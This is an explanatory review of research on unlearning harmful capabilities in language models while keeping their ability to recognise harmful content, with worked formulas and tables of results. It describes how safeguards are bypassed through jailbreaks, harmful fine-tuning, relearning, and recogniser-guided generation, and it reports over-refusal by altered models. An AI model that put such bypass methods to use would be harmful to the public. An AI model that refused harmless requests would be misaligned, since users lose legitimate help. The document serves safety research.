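# Removing a model's ability to produce harmful content while keeping its ability to recognise it

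## Why a model may need to know what it must not produce

Developers usually want to stop language models from producing harmful material, and one way to do this is to remove what a model has learned about it. But many models also have to recognise harmful material, which may require some of the same knowledge.

A social media company that uses a language model to moderate posts wants the model to recognise harmful content but not produce it. If a moderator pastes in a hateful post about an ethnic minority and asks whether it is hateful, the model should say yes and perhaps name the rule the post breaks. If someone later asks the same model to write such a post, it should refuse. Recognition here means telling that a text is harmful, or what kind of harm it does, while production means writing the harmful text or supplying the harmful information.

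Harmful material here includes toxic language and dangerous knowledge. Toxic language is abusive, hateful or demeaning text, such as slurs, and its harm lies mostly in its wording and tone. Dangerous knowledge consists of facts or procedures that would help someone do serious damage, such as the steps for making a pathogen spread more easily, and it can be harmful even when politely worded. Findings about toxic language often don't apply to dangerous knowledge, so it matters which of the two each experiment tested.

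### How training gives a model both abilities

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it is given the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually follows would have received a slightly higher probability. The penalty at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. The penalty is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The goal of training is to make the total penalty as small as possible.

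The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of AI capabilities, risks and safeguards, describes how developers train models in stages. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. Fine-tuning then uses a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to teach the model to answer questions, follow instructions or apply a company's rulebook. Refusal training is a kind of fine-tuning in which developers show the model harmful requests together with refusals, or reward it for refusing, until it is likely to refuse such requests.

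Nothing in next-token training separates reading from writing. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, write that it "inherently entangles" the ability to understand a text with the ability to generate it. A formula from Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, helps to show why. They treat text as the product of hidden concepts, such as its topic or its tone. If x is the text so far, y the next token and c a combination of concepts, then

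p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c) · p(c | x), summed over all values of c.

Recognition is the factor p(c | x), the probability that the concepts are present given the text so far. Production needs something close to the factor p(y | c), the probability of a token given the concepts. Suppose the opening of a post makes it 80% likely that the post is hostile, and that an insult comes next in 10% of hostile posts and 0.1% of other posts. The right probability for an insult is then 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.001, or about 8%. A model can hardly get this right across many different posts without some internal estimate of hostility, so training rewards forming one. But a model that has learned this probability will also write the insult about 8% of the time if someone lets it continue the post.

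A model's ability to recognise harmful content is closely, but not completely, tied to its ability to produce it. A harmless reply to a hateful post carries information about the post, and Wang and colleagues use this to let a model read hateful text without training it to predict the hateful words.

### Reading recognition off the activations

Liu and colleagues go on to prove something about a model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes on the way to its output. Under certain conditions the final activations f(x) satisfy

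f(x) ≈ A · log p(c | x) + b,

where log p(c | x) is the list of log-probabilities of all the concept combinations, A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. The proof assumes plentiful data, training that has converged, and text that almost determines the concepts behind it. Real training meets those conditions only roughly, though experiments on the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families of models gave results consistent with the theory.

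If activations represent concepts this simply, a simple tool should be able to read them out. A linear probe is a classifier that takes the activations h for a text and computes one weighted sum, w · h + b, with a high score counting as, for instance, "toxic". Researchers fit w and b to examples that people have labelled, without changing the model. Wang and colleagues used a probe to test recognition of toxic comments. They fitted it to the last-layer activations for 8,000 online comments, half of them toxic, then tested it on 2,000 held-out comments, and averaged the results over three random samples. They measured AUROC, which is the chance that the probe scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

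Probes can also distinguish between types of harm. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) describes a probe that sorts harmful prompts into ten categories, with an average AUROC of 0.937 on new prompts. The score was highest for hate (0.972) and lowest for harassment (0.889). With shuffled labels it fell to 0.497, about chance, so the probe was detecting real differences between the categories.

It is less clear what the model learned. A probe can show that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it in its answers. The ten categories were also nearly as easy to separate after the first layer (0.903), which suggests that much of the signal is vocabulary and that a high probe score need not mean the model understands the harm deeply.

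### The blind-spot argument

Unlearning means changing an already trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities. The developer supplies a forget set, which contains examples whose effect should be removed, and a retain set, which contains examples on which behaviour should stay the same. The most direct method, gradient ascent, adjusts the weights to increase the loss on the forget set, while ordinary training on the retain set limits the damage elsewhere. Other methods act on the activations. RMU, for example, pushes them towards a random direction when the model processes text from the forget set. Data filtering removes unwanted documents before training, so the model never learns from them.

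Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, define the goal of unlearning strictly. The updated model should no longer show or retain any of the knowledge or behaviour in the forget set, and it should perform no worse on unrelated tasks. If the moderation company used hateful posts as its forget set, labelling such posts would be a related task, so the definition would not require the model to stay good at it. A model that fully met the definition might therefore be useless as a moderator.

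Barez and colleagues argue that removing a model's knowledge of dual-use subjects, which have both harmful and legitimate uses, can create blind spots in its safety mechanisms. In their example, a model that has lost its detailed understanding of computer security vulnerabilities may fail to identify and avoid similar ones in new settings. Safety guardrails may therefore need some of the knowledge that developers plan to remove.

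They argue this from one example, with no experiment of their own, and much depends on how much knowledge a guardrail needs, which the word "some" doesn't specify. A model can probably tell that a question is about making a virus more contagious without knowing the answer. Hate speech seems harder to recognise without knowing how to produce it, because the words and stereotypes that make a post hateful are the ones its author had to know. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) speculate along similar lines that models may need exposure to harmful text in order to resist general tendencies, such as toxicity or going along with harmful requests, but that developers can safely filter out precise scientific knowledge.

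One experiment on dangerous knowledge does lend the blind-spot argument some support. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, fine-tuned a model with 14 billion weights to refuse hazardous biology questions, and also to answer those same questions whenever a special marker stood before the answer. They varied the share of correct answers in the training examples from 30% to 100% and held the rest of the fine-tuning data and the settings fixed. Then they measured how selective the refusals were, using the formula

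selectivity = 1 − (refusal rate on benign questions ÷ refusal rate on hazardous questions).

A model scores 0 for selectivity if it refuses hazardous and non-hazardous questions at the same rate, and 1 if it refuses only the hazardous ones. Models that could still answer more hazardous biology questions under the marker tended to be more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54 across 24 runs.

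That is a moderate relationship in a single model, and feeding a model wrong answers differs from removing what it knows. The result also suggests a somewhat different failure from the one Barez and colleagues describe. The models that knew less were less precise in separating harmful requests from harmless ones. They tended to refuse harmless requests because they resembled harmful ones (over-refusal), instead of simply missing dangerous questions.

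### Why refusal training is not enough

Leaving harmful knowledge in a model may help it refuse well, but it also leaves the model able to produce harmful material. Refusal training doesn't reliably prevent this, because people find ways around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Many current models resist older tricks, such as putting the request in Morse code, but attackers keep finding new ones.

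Someone who can change the weights can get around safeguards even more easily. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work by Jain and colleagues that likens the effect of fine-tuning to a "wrapper" over abilities that remain in the model, so a little more fine-tuning can revive them. They also report that safeguards added after pretraining tend not to last beyond a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still describes safety fine-tuning in similar terms.

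Research on activations suggests how a model can lose its ability to refuse while keeping its other abilities. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares activations at the last token of the user's request with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests tended to cluster together whether or not the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, activations clustered by whether the model refused, and those for harmful requests that it accepted were closer to those for harmless requests.

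To check that the difference was causal, the researchers appended a question to a harmless request, asking whether the request could cause harm, and shifted the model's activations as it answered. Shifting them toward the harmful cluster changed the answer from no to yes. Shifting them along the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer at no, even though the same shift makes a model refuse harmless requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similar separation in GPT-OSS, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, where the directions for harmfulness and refusal are nearly perpendicular (cosine 0.16).

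Recognising harmful requests may be necessary for a model to refuse them precisely, but it is not sufficient. Zhao and colleagues examined models that had been fine-tuned to accept harmful requests and found that the internal signal of harmfulness had barely changed. The models still registered the requests as harmful but answered them anyway.

These weaknesses are the main reason to remove the ability altogether. But unlearning has a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues point out that many unlearning methods mask an ability without eliminating it, and that fine-tuning on a small amount of data, even harmless and unrelated data, can bring hazardous knowledge back. *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, says it is contested whether unlearning beats safety training, because attacks can bypass refusals but fine-tuning can also undo much of RMU's effect.

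### Two meanings of "robust"

Researchers call a model robust when it keeps handling harmful input well. A robust moderation model correctly labels a hateful post that contains a misspelled slur, and refuses to write such a post even when the request is framed as fiction. Testers measure robustness by giving the model plain and disguised harmful inputs and counting its mistakes.

Researchers also call a model robust when a removed ability is hard to restore, though "relearning resistance" is a clearer name for this property. Testers measure it by fine-tuning the model on the removed material and counting the steps or tokens of text it takes for the ability to return.

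A method can make a model more resistant to relearning harmful content but do little to improve how it handles harmful input, or even make that worse. O'Brien and colleagues filtered text on dual-use biology out of pretraining, and the resulting models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But the models still used hazardous information effectively when it appeared in the prompt, as it might if a search tool had retrieved it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) raises the same objection to unlearning, since a prompt can supply the information that training removed.

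O'Brien and colleagues note that filtering toxic and other harmful text out of training data sometimes made safety-trained models less able to resist attacks through prompts. In their own tests, filtering did not consistently make such models more resistant to fine-tuning.

Lee and colleagues instead keep the model's hazardous knowledge so it refuses more selectively, but they assume that no attacker has access to its weights.

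That assumption works for the moderation company, which can run its model on its own servers and has more to fear from misspelled slurs, but not for a developer who publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Nobody can recall the downloaded copies, and the developer has to expect that someone will try to train the missing ability back in.

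## Deciding what to remove and what to keep

A developer first has to decide exactly which abilities to remove, whether it runs the model on its own servers or publishes the weights. "Knowing about harm" is too vague a target because it covers at least seven abilities, and a model can have some without the others. For instance, Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions inside a model. *HARC* (2026) adds that jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past a model's refusals, work by suppressing both before the answer begins.

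Phishing makes a good example because it does real harm but is hardly secret. In a phishing email, a criminal poses as a trusted sender, such as a bank, to trick the reader into giving away a password or money. The email is usually polite, so it isn't toxic language, and writing one takes no specialist science. The moderation company might sort the seven abilities like this:

| Ability | In the case of phishing | Decision |
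|---|---|---|
| Noticing the subject | Seeing that a message asks for login details, or that a user is asking about phishing | Keep |
| Telling harmful from harmless | Separating a fake bank notice from a genuine one | Keep |
| Naming the kind of harm | Labelling the fake as password theft and not ordinary spam | Keep |
| Explaining why it is harmful | Pointing to the odd sender address and the false deadline | Keep |
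| Refusing coherently | Declining to write a fake notice and giving a clear reason | Keep |
| Serving legitimate uses | Teaching staff to spot fakes, or writing a real bank notice | Keep, except for finished fakes |
| Supplying the harmful content | Writing a convincing fake that is ready to send | Remove |

The hardest decision is what to do about legitimate uses. A company that tests its staff with mock phishing emails wants realistic ones, and a criminal could send the same text. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that unlearning can change a model or its outputs but cannot control what people do with those outputs. The developer must either deny security trainers a finished email or accept that some criminals will get one too.

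A model's explanation of why content is harmful can also help someone produce it. Telling a potential victim that a false deadline is a warning sign is useful, but a line-by-line critique of a fake notice helps the person writing it. The developer has to limit explanations more strictly for dangerous knowledge, since a full account of why a procedure works may contain most of the procedure. A model can still say that a request would help someone make a pathogen spread more easily, without explaining further.

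### Whether judging and producing come apart

A judgement contains much less information than the content it judges. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit, and a choice among ten categories carries log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If the writer of a 100-token message has eight equally plausible choices for each token, the message carries 100 × log₂ 8 = 300 bits. A model could lose much of that detail and still reach the right verdict.

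But a yes-or-no answer can depend on a lot of knowledge, as it does when judging whether a mathematical proof is valid. The information argument therefore shows only that a model could lose the ability to produce harmful content and still recognise it. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights that a model needs in order to answer harmful requests. They collected harmful answers from jailbroken copies of each model, and for every weight W they calculated

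I = W · ∂L/∂W,

where L is the −log p penalty on the harmful answer. Setting a weight to zero changes L by roughly −I, so a strongly negative I marks a weight that helps to produce the answer. They made a similar calculation for ordinary instructions, spared the weights that mattered most for those, and set the remaining harmful-answer weights to zero.

The researchers removed only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. They tested one Llama model and two larger Qwen models under eight jailbreaks, using a classifier that gave high scores only to answers with specific, relevant detail. Harmfulness scores fell sharply. The altered models could still recognise harmful requests, refuse them and explain the risks. They went back to refusing even when the researchers had written the opening of a harmful answer for them. When the researchers also disabled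 refusal, the models often produced incoherent text.

This is good evidence that a model can recognise harmful content without an intact ability to produce it. But the altered models followed instructions somewhat less well and refused too many requests, including some harmless questions about financial advice. Fine-tuning on a few harmful examples also largely restored the harmful answers, which suggests that the underlying knowledge had survived. When Orgad and colleagues tried the same method on factual knowledge, they could not separate it from the model's other abilities. The method seems to disable the mechanism for answering harmful requests and leave the facts in place. That could suit the moderation company, but not a developer who publishes the weights, because anyone could then fine-tune the model to restore the harmful answers.

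The separation between the two abilities also seems to depend on how developers trained the model. Removing harmful answers damaged the other abilities of safety-trained models much less than those of the same models after pretraining alone. In OLMo 3, an open model, the separation grew gradually across successive versions during safety training, especially once developers trained the model on preferences between answers. An instruction-following Mistral model without explicit safety training showed no separation once the researchers disabled its refusals. A developer therefore cannot assume that the two abilities are separable in a model that has only been pretrained.

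Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, traced cause and effect through the layers of several models and found a similar division. Early layers detect that a prompt is harmful and later layers produce the harmful text, so the later layers are the more natural place to intervene. But they found that the later layers receive the harmfulness signal from the earlier ones, so the two abilities are still connected.

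### When a recogniser can steer a generator

Even if a model has lost the ability to produce harmful material, someone may be able to combine its ability to recognise such material with a generator from elsewhere. By Bayes' rule,

p(text | harmful) ∝ p(harmful | text) · p(text).

An ordinary generator supplies p(text), and a recogniser supplies p(harmful | text). Someone with access to both can generate many texts, score them with the recogniser and keep those rated most likely to be harmful.

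In 2021, a drug company showed how this could work with molecules. The organisers of an arms control conference in Switzerland had invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak about the misuse of AI in drug discovery. According to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), the company had software that penalised toxicity when it searched for new drugs. The company changed the software to reward toxicity instead, so the score meant to keep patients safe now guided a search for harmful molecules. Within hours, the software had proposed tens of thousands of molecules with high predicted toxicity. The company made none of them. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug research, stresses that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect such software, not that the molecules were toxic.

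How much a recogniser helps someone find harmful outputs depends partly on what the generator can already produce. Suppose one in 1,000 of a generator's outputs is harmful, and a recogniser flags 90% of harmful outputs and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 outputs, it will flag 90 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones, so about 8% of the flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 0.1% of all outputs. But the recogniser can't find harmful outputs that the generator never produces.

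How much a recogniser helps someone work out a dangerous procedure also depends on what it scores. If a procedure has ten steps, each with ten options of which only one works, someone who can check only the finished procedure may need up to 10 billion tries, but someone who can check each step needs at most 100. A recogniser that identifies only the subject doesn't help in this way, because the right and wrong versions of the procedure all have the same dangerous subject.

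For dangerous knowledge, a developer can fairly safely keep a model's ability to notice the subject and name the kind of harm. The ability to judge whether a technical procedure would work is much closer to the ability to produce harmful content, so the developer should remove it. This distinction is harder to draw for toxic language. A hateful post is short and needs no correct facts, so a general-purpose generator might produce one by chance after a modest number of tries, and a score for how hateful a text is could guide it towards something worse.

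### Rebuilding a removed ability from harmless parts

A model may regain an ability even without a recogniser. Barez and colleagues distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge. They warn that a model that has lost specific knowledge of computer security might reconstruct an exploit from basic programming concepts, and that a model without knowledge of one chemical synthesis might find another route from different materials.

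They offer these as risks and report no experiment of their own that measures how often the risks occur. A model would need enough skill to find the missing steps, so the risk should grow as models get better at reasoning. A developer also can't confirm a removal just by asking the model for the deleted facts, and has to test whether it can still complete the task by another route.

With phishing, there may be little to remove. A fake bank notice consists of a greeting, a request and a deadline, all of which appear in genuine notices, and sometimes only the link differs. A model that can write the genuine notice has nearly everything it needs to write the fake. Removing that ability would also remove much of the model's ability to write business correspondence, so in practice "remove" in the last row of the table has to mean "refuse", perhaps with a separate filter on the model's output.

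Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that removing all of high school chemistry from a model would destroy a great deal of legitimate knowledge, even though someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from it. They add that a formula alone is not enough to make a molecule. They do see clearer targets for removal, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus or intimate images that people never agreed to share, but dual-use subjects rarely have such clear boundaries.

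A developer can also remove too little. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, yet the model could still draw something very like him because it had learned from people's personal photographs. This example involves leftover traces more than recombination, but a forget set can fail in much the same way, because deleting the obvious documents may leave many others that teach the same thing.

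Other parts of the system may also need the knowledge that the developer removed from the model. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter that blocks Spiderman pictures must be able to identify Spiderman, and probably learned to do so from pictures of him. A developer can move recognition from the main model to a guard model, a separate classifier that checks the main model's inputs and outputs, but some part of the system must still have it. This protects only people who use the whole system, because anyone who downloads the main model by itself gets it without the guard model.

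### Why toxic language and dangerous knowledge need different methods

The seven abilities apply to both toxic language and dangerous knowledge, but a method that works on one may fail on the other. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, argue that models represent the two differently. They cite research that found factual knowledge concentrated at particular tokens, such as the subject of a sentence, and in particular ranges of layers. They also cite work that linked toxic output mainly to later layers.

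Linear probes for toxicity fitted at different layers of Llama 3.1 8B had directions with a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of layers, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. The direction that marks toxicity therefore changes as text passes through the model, so a method that acts on a single layer may miss much of the model's representation of toxicity.

They therefore used two training objectives. For dangerous knowledge, they modified RMU. The original method minimises the squared distance between the activations h on the forget set and a scaled copy of a random direction u, while theirs minimises

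1 − cos(h, u),

so that only the direction of the activations matters and not their length. For toxicity, they minimised

Σ (hᵢ · wᵢ)²,

where hᵢ is the activation at the last token of a toxic text in layer i, and wᵢ is the direction of that layer's toxicity probe. The sum covers nine layers from the early, middle and late parts of the model. In both cases, a second term kept activations on ordinary Wikipedia text close to those of the original model, and a reinforcement learning procedure adjusted the balance between the two terms during training.

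Atil and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions related to weapons and cyberattacks, and general knowledge with MMLU, another multiple-choice test. To measure toxicity, they had the models continue prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and scored the results with a classifier. The objective designed for toxicity reduced it by 6–24%, while the dangerous-knowledge objective reduced it by only 2–3%.

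They also combined forgetting and general knowledge in a single score,

S = U × (R − 0.25) ÷ 0.75,

where U is how well the model has forgotten, from 0 to 1, and R is its accuracy on MMLU. Guessing would give an R of 0.25 and therefore a score of 0. The table compares the original models with the results of standard RMU and of the new methods.

| Model | Knowledge: original | RMU | New method | Toxicity: original | RMU | New method |
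|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

RMU, the dangerous-knowledge method, didn't improve the toxicity score of any model, which supports the case for separate methods. But the new toxicity method gained only 0.02 or 0.03 on three of the four models. Llama's score of 0.00 means that RMU reduced its general knowledge to about the level of guessing. The paper also reports no test of the toxicity objective on dangerous knowledge, so the experiment shows a failure to transfer in only one direction.

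Atil and colleagues did not test whether the model could still recognise toxic text, which is the larger gap for anyone building a moderator. Their toxicity objective pushes the activations for toxic text towards a right angle with the direction that a linear probe uses to detect toxicity. If it succeeds completely, the part of the probe's score that comes from this direction becomes zero for every toxic text. A new probe might still detect toxicity from elsewhere in the activations, but the method could weaken the recognition that a moderator depends on.

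When Orgad and colleagues removed weights they had identified using only requests for malware, the model also produced much less hate speech, and the same happened between most other pairs of harms. Their method targeted the mechanism for complying with harmful requests, which different harms can share even when they draw on different knowledge. A developer who wants a model to stop complying may therefore be able to treat many harms together, but one who wants to remove the underlying knowledge probably needs a method for each.

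### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

Researchers also disagree about whether methods like these should count as unlearning at all. In *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), the authors want to reserve the word for deleting the influence of specified training data. If D is all the training data and F is the forget set, the standard of comparison is a model that someone trains from scratch on D without F. An unlearning method succeeds when

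Dist(unlearned model, retrained model) ≤ τ,

where Dist measures the difference between the two and τ is how much difference one will tolerate. Because training involves chance, the definition compares the range of models that each process might produce, and not two individual models.

Yoon and colleagues base their argument on cases where a model learns something general from the forget set. Suppose a developer trains a model on someone else's worked mathematics solutions without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics as a result. Further training might stop it from reproducing those solutions but leave it able to solve new problems with the skill it gained. A model that had never seen the solutions would lack that extra skill. They conclude that the first model has not unlearned the data, even if it no longer reproduces the solutions.

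Accepting their definition would mean renaming most methods. Gradient ascent would become suppression, RMU would become obfuscation, and training a model to say "I don't know" would become refusal. A low score on WMDP would show that the developer had suppressed a capability, but not whether any data's influence had been removed. Data filtering, however, produces the model that the definition uses as its standard, provided the filter catches everything in the forget set.

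Comparing the unlearned model with one retrained without the forget set would change what counts as a good result. Researchers often treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better, but a retrained model might still answer some of those questions from other documents. A model that refused every question would get a perfect forgetting score on that measure while behaving nothing like the retrained model.

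This definition, like the strict one from Barez and colleagues, could leave the moderation company without a working moderator if the model learned to recognise hate speech from the forget set. Yoon and colleagues accept such losses, and say that a method designed to preserve an ability that came from the forget set may be very useful but is not unlearning. By their standard, the company is not asking for unlearning, and should judge the result by how the model behaves.

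Yoon and colleagues say that researchers who can't afford to retrain a large model just to check a deletion can use a substitute, such as the last version saved before the data went in, provided they say what it stands in for. They would also accept "unlearning" as a broad term with qualifiers, if each qualifier had its own standard of evidence.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, propose nearly the reverse. They would use "untraining" for deleting particular examples and "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour that the forget set only samples. Suppose a company has a forget set of 1,000 hateful posts, but the training data contained a million. Perfect untraining would match a model retrained without those 1,000, which would write hate speech about as well as before because it would still have seen the other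 999,000. Unlearning would aim to match a model that had seen none of the million.

The difference affects which methods a developer should expect to work. Triantafillou and colleagues point to research on corrupted training data, in which methods that worked when researchers had identified all the bad examples failed badly when they had identified only some. Developers who remove hate speech or dangerous biology will nearly always have identified only some of the relevant examples. Triantafillou and colleagues also concede that some general abilities come from so many different examples that no definable set of data accounts for them, so their definition doesn't cover those abilities. The ability to write a phishing email may well be one of them.

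Neither definition describes a model that recognises hate speech but can't write it. A model retrained without a few hateful posts would keep both abilities, and one trained without any might have little of either. Many researchers use the word more loosely, in a way that can include the company's goal. But the company has to specify how much recognition the model should keep, because a retrained model can't serve as the standard.

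## Toxic language: filtering it out, or reading it without learning to write it

The simplest way to keep a model from learning to write hateful posts is to filter them out of its training data. The moderation company would then have a model that had seen very little of what it is supposed to recognise. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this matters by pretraining models with 1.5 billion weights on text passed through a wide range of filters. The models are small by today's standards, but the experiment tested both recognition and production.

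### What filtering costs

The researchers started from C4, a large collection of web pages, and scored each document with Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from the company Jigsaw. Its scores run from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely). They deleted everything above a chosen threshold and pretrained a new model on the rest. For one model they used an inverse filter, which deleted documents scoring below 0.06.

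To test recognition, they fine-tuned every model on the same labelled examples of offensive or hateful text and then scored it on new examples. Because the fine-tuning was identical, any systematic difference had to come from pretraining. The examples came from Social Bias Frames (posts labelled for offensiveness), Toxigen (statements about minority groups) and two rounds of DynaHate (a deliberately difficult set of hate speech). To test production, they gave the models prompts that tend to draw out toxic text and scored the continuations with Perspective API. The table's last two columns give the average percentage change from the model with no toxicity filter.

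| Filter | Data left | Social Bias Frames | Toxigen | DynaHate 3 | DynaHate 4 | Recognition | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse | 92.2% | 93.2 | 91.4 | 90.0 | 85.7 | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | 90.7 | 91.3 | 87.7 | 83.4 | −0.7% | 0 |
| Above 0.9 | 94.9% | 90.4 | 90.6 | 87.5 | 83.9 | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | 90.5 | 90.5 | 86.1 | 82.8 | −1.6% | −23.8% |
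| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | 89.8 | 90.5 | 86.9 | 81.9 | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | 89.4 | 90.2 | 82.1 | 75.6 | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Moderate filtering looks like a good trade-off here. Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and recognition by less than 2%. The strictest filter halved toxic output, but recognition of the hardest hate speech fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while the Toxigen score hardly moved. Moderators need the most help with hard cases, so the average understates how much useful recognition was lost. The model trained with the inverse filter, which kept every toxic document, had the best recognition on all four tests and also wrote the most toxic text.

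These filters also shrink the training data, and a model trained on less data may get worse at everything. Longpre and colleagues give this as a possible reason that scores on unrelated question-answering tests also fell. But some of their other results suggest that shrinkage isn't the main reason for the loss of recognition. Removing all the code and mathematics from the Pile, another large text collection, left 80.9% of the data and raised recognition by 0.2%, while a toxicity filter that left 80.7% lowered it by 1.6%. When they removed more than half of C4 for low quality instead of toxicity, recognition rose by 1.8%.

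Code and low-quality web pages are imperfect controls because a model can learn little about hate speech from either. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, a 2026 study of very small models, used a better control, though it measured social bias and not recognition. It compared deleting all the toxic sentences in a corpus, about 3.4% of the total, with deleting the same number of non-toxic sentences. General performance fell slightly and by about the same amount in both cases, but bias fell much more when the toxic sentences were deleted. Deleting toxic text can therefore have a different effect from deleting other text, and a developer who wants to know how a filter affects recognition should run the same comparison.

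Some of these differences may also be due to chance, because Longpre and colleagues could train only one model for most settings. They report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, which differ by as much as 1.9 points (91.2 and 93.1 on Social Bias Frames), more than most of the losses from mild filtering. Against the higher baseline, the inverse filter's lead on Social Bias Frames nearly disappears, although it still leads on the other tests. The 8.6-point fall on the hardest test is much too large to dismiss as chance.

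Longpre and colleagues recommend that developers prioritise recognition during pretraining and use later methods to curb toxic output. Their results come from models fine-tuned on labelled hate speech, and that fine-tuning probably repaired some of the damage. They suspect that models working from a prompt alone would show a similar pattern, but did not test any.

### The filter's own mistakes

How well a filter works depends on the classifier that scores the documents. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained models with 1.4 billion weights on C4 after removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. They sampled 25 continuations of each toxic prompt. The model trained on unfiltered data wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the prompts, and the model trained on the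 most heavily filtered data did so for 41%.

But toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless text that mentions gay people or is written in African-American English. Filtering therefore removed a lot of text by and about marginalised groups, and the models became worse at handling such text, even when it was positive. This is a serious fault in a model used for moderation, because these groups are among the main targets of hate speech, and a model trained on little ordinary writing about them has less to compare the abuse with.

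Thresholds don't transfer well between projects either. Welbl and colleagues removed 15% of C4 with a cut-off of 0.2, while Longpre and colleagues removed 39% with a cut-off of 0.3, which should have removed less. Part of the gap may be because Longpre and colleagues used a version of C4 that hadn't been filtered with its original list of banned words. Perspective API may also have changed between the two studies, since outside users can't see when its owner updates it.

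Welbl and colleagues also tried checking the model's output instead of filtering its training data. A separate classifier read each continuation, and if it looked toxic the model generated another, up to four in all. This reduced the figure for toxic prompts from 87% to 31%, lower than with the strictest data filter, and combining the two methods reduced it to 8%. A company that runs its own model can use a guard model like this without removing any toxic training data.

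Some researchers rewrite toxic text instead of deleting it. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes using a language model to clean up 100,000 pairs of messages from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and sexist posts. The rewritten messages scored as less toxic than conversations that the same model had generated from scratch. In *Detoxification for LLM* (2026), models trained on a rewritten corpus produced much less toxic text and did about as well on other tasks. Rewriting can save facts that a filter would discard, which makes it attractive for a general assistant. It helps a moderator less, because it removes the abusive wording that the moderator has to recognise.

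### Adding toxic text and steering away from it

If recognition improves with exposure, a developer could add toxic text on purpose and suppress the output afterwards. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* with OLMo 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They pretrained two models at each level of 4chan text, from none to 25% of the total, and kept the amount of clean C4 text fixed. A shortage of clean text therefore can't explain the results, but the models with more 4chan were also trained on more text overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion.

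Recognition on Toxigen improved steadily as the share of 4chan grew. Li and colleagues expected a further benefit, which has to do with how models store concepts. A model usually represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other concepts j,

where each v is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. Some overlap is unavoidable. With N concepts in M dimensions, where N is larger than M, at least one concept must have an entanglement of

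√((N − M) ÷ ((N − 1) × M))

or more. In a toy model with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, that comes to 0.43. When Li and colleagues gave the toy model more examples of a rare concept, its entanglement fell towards the level of the common ones.

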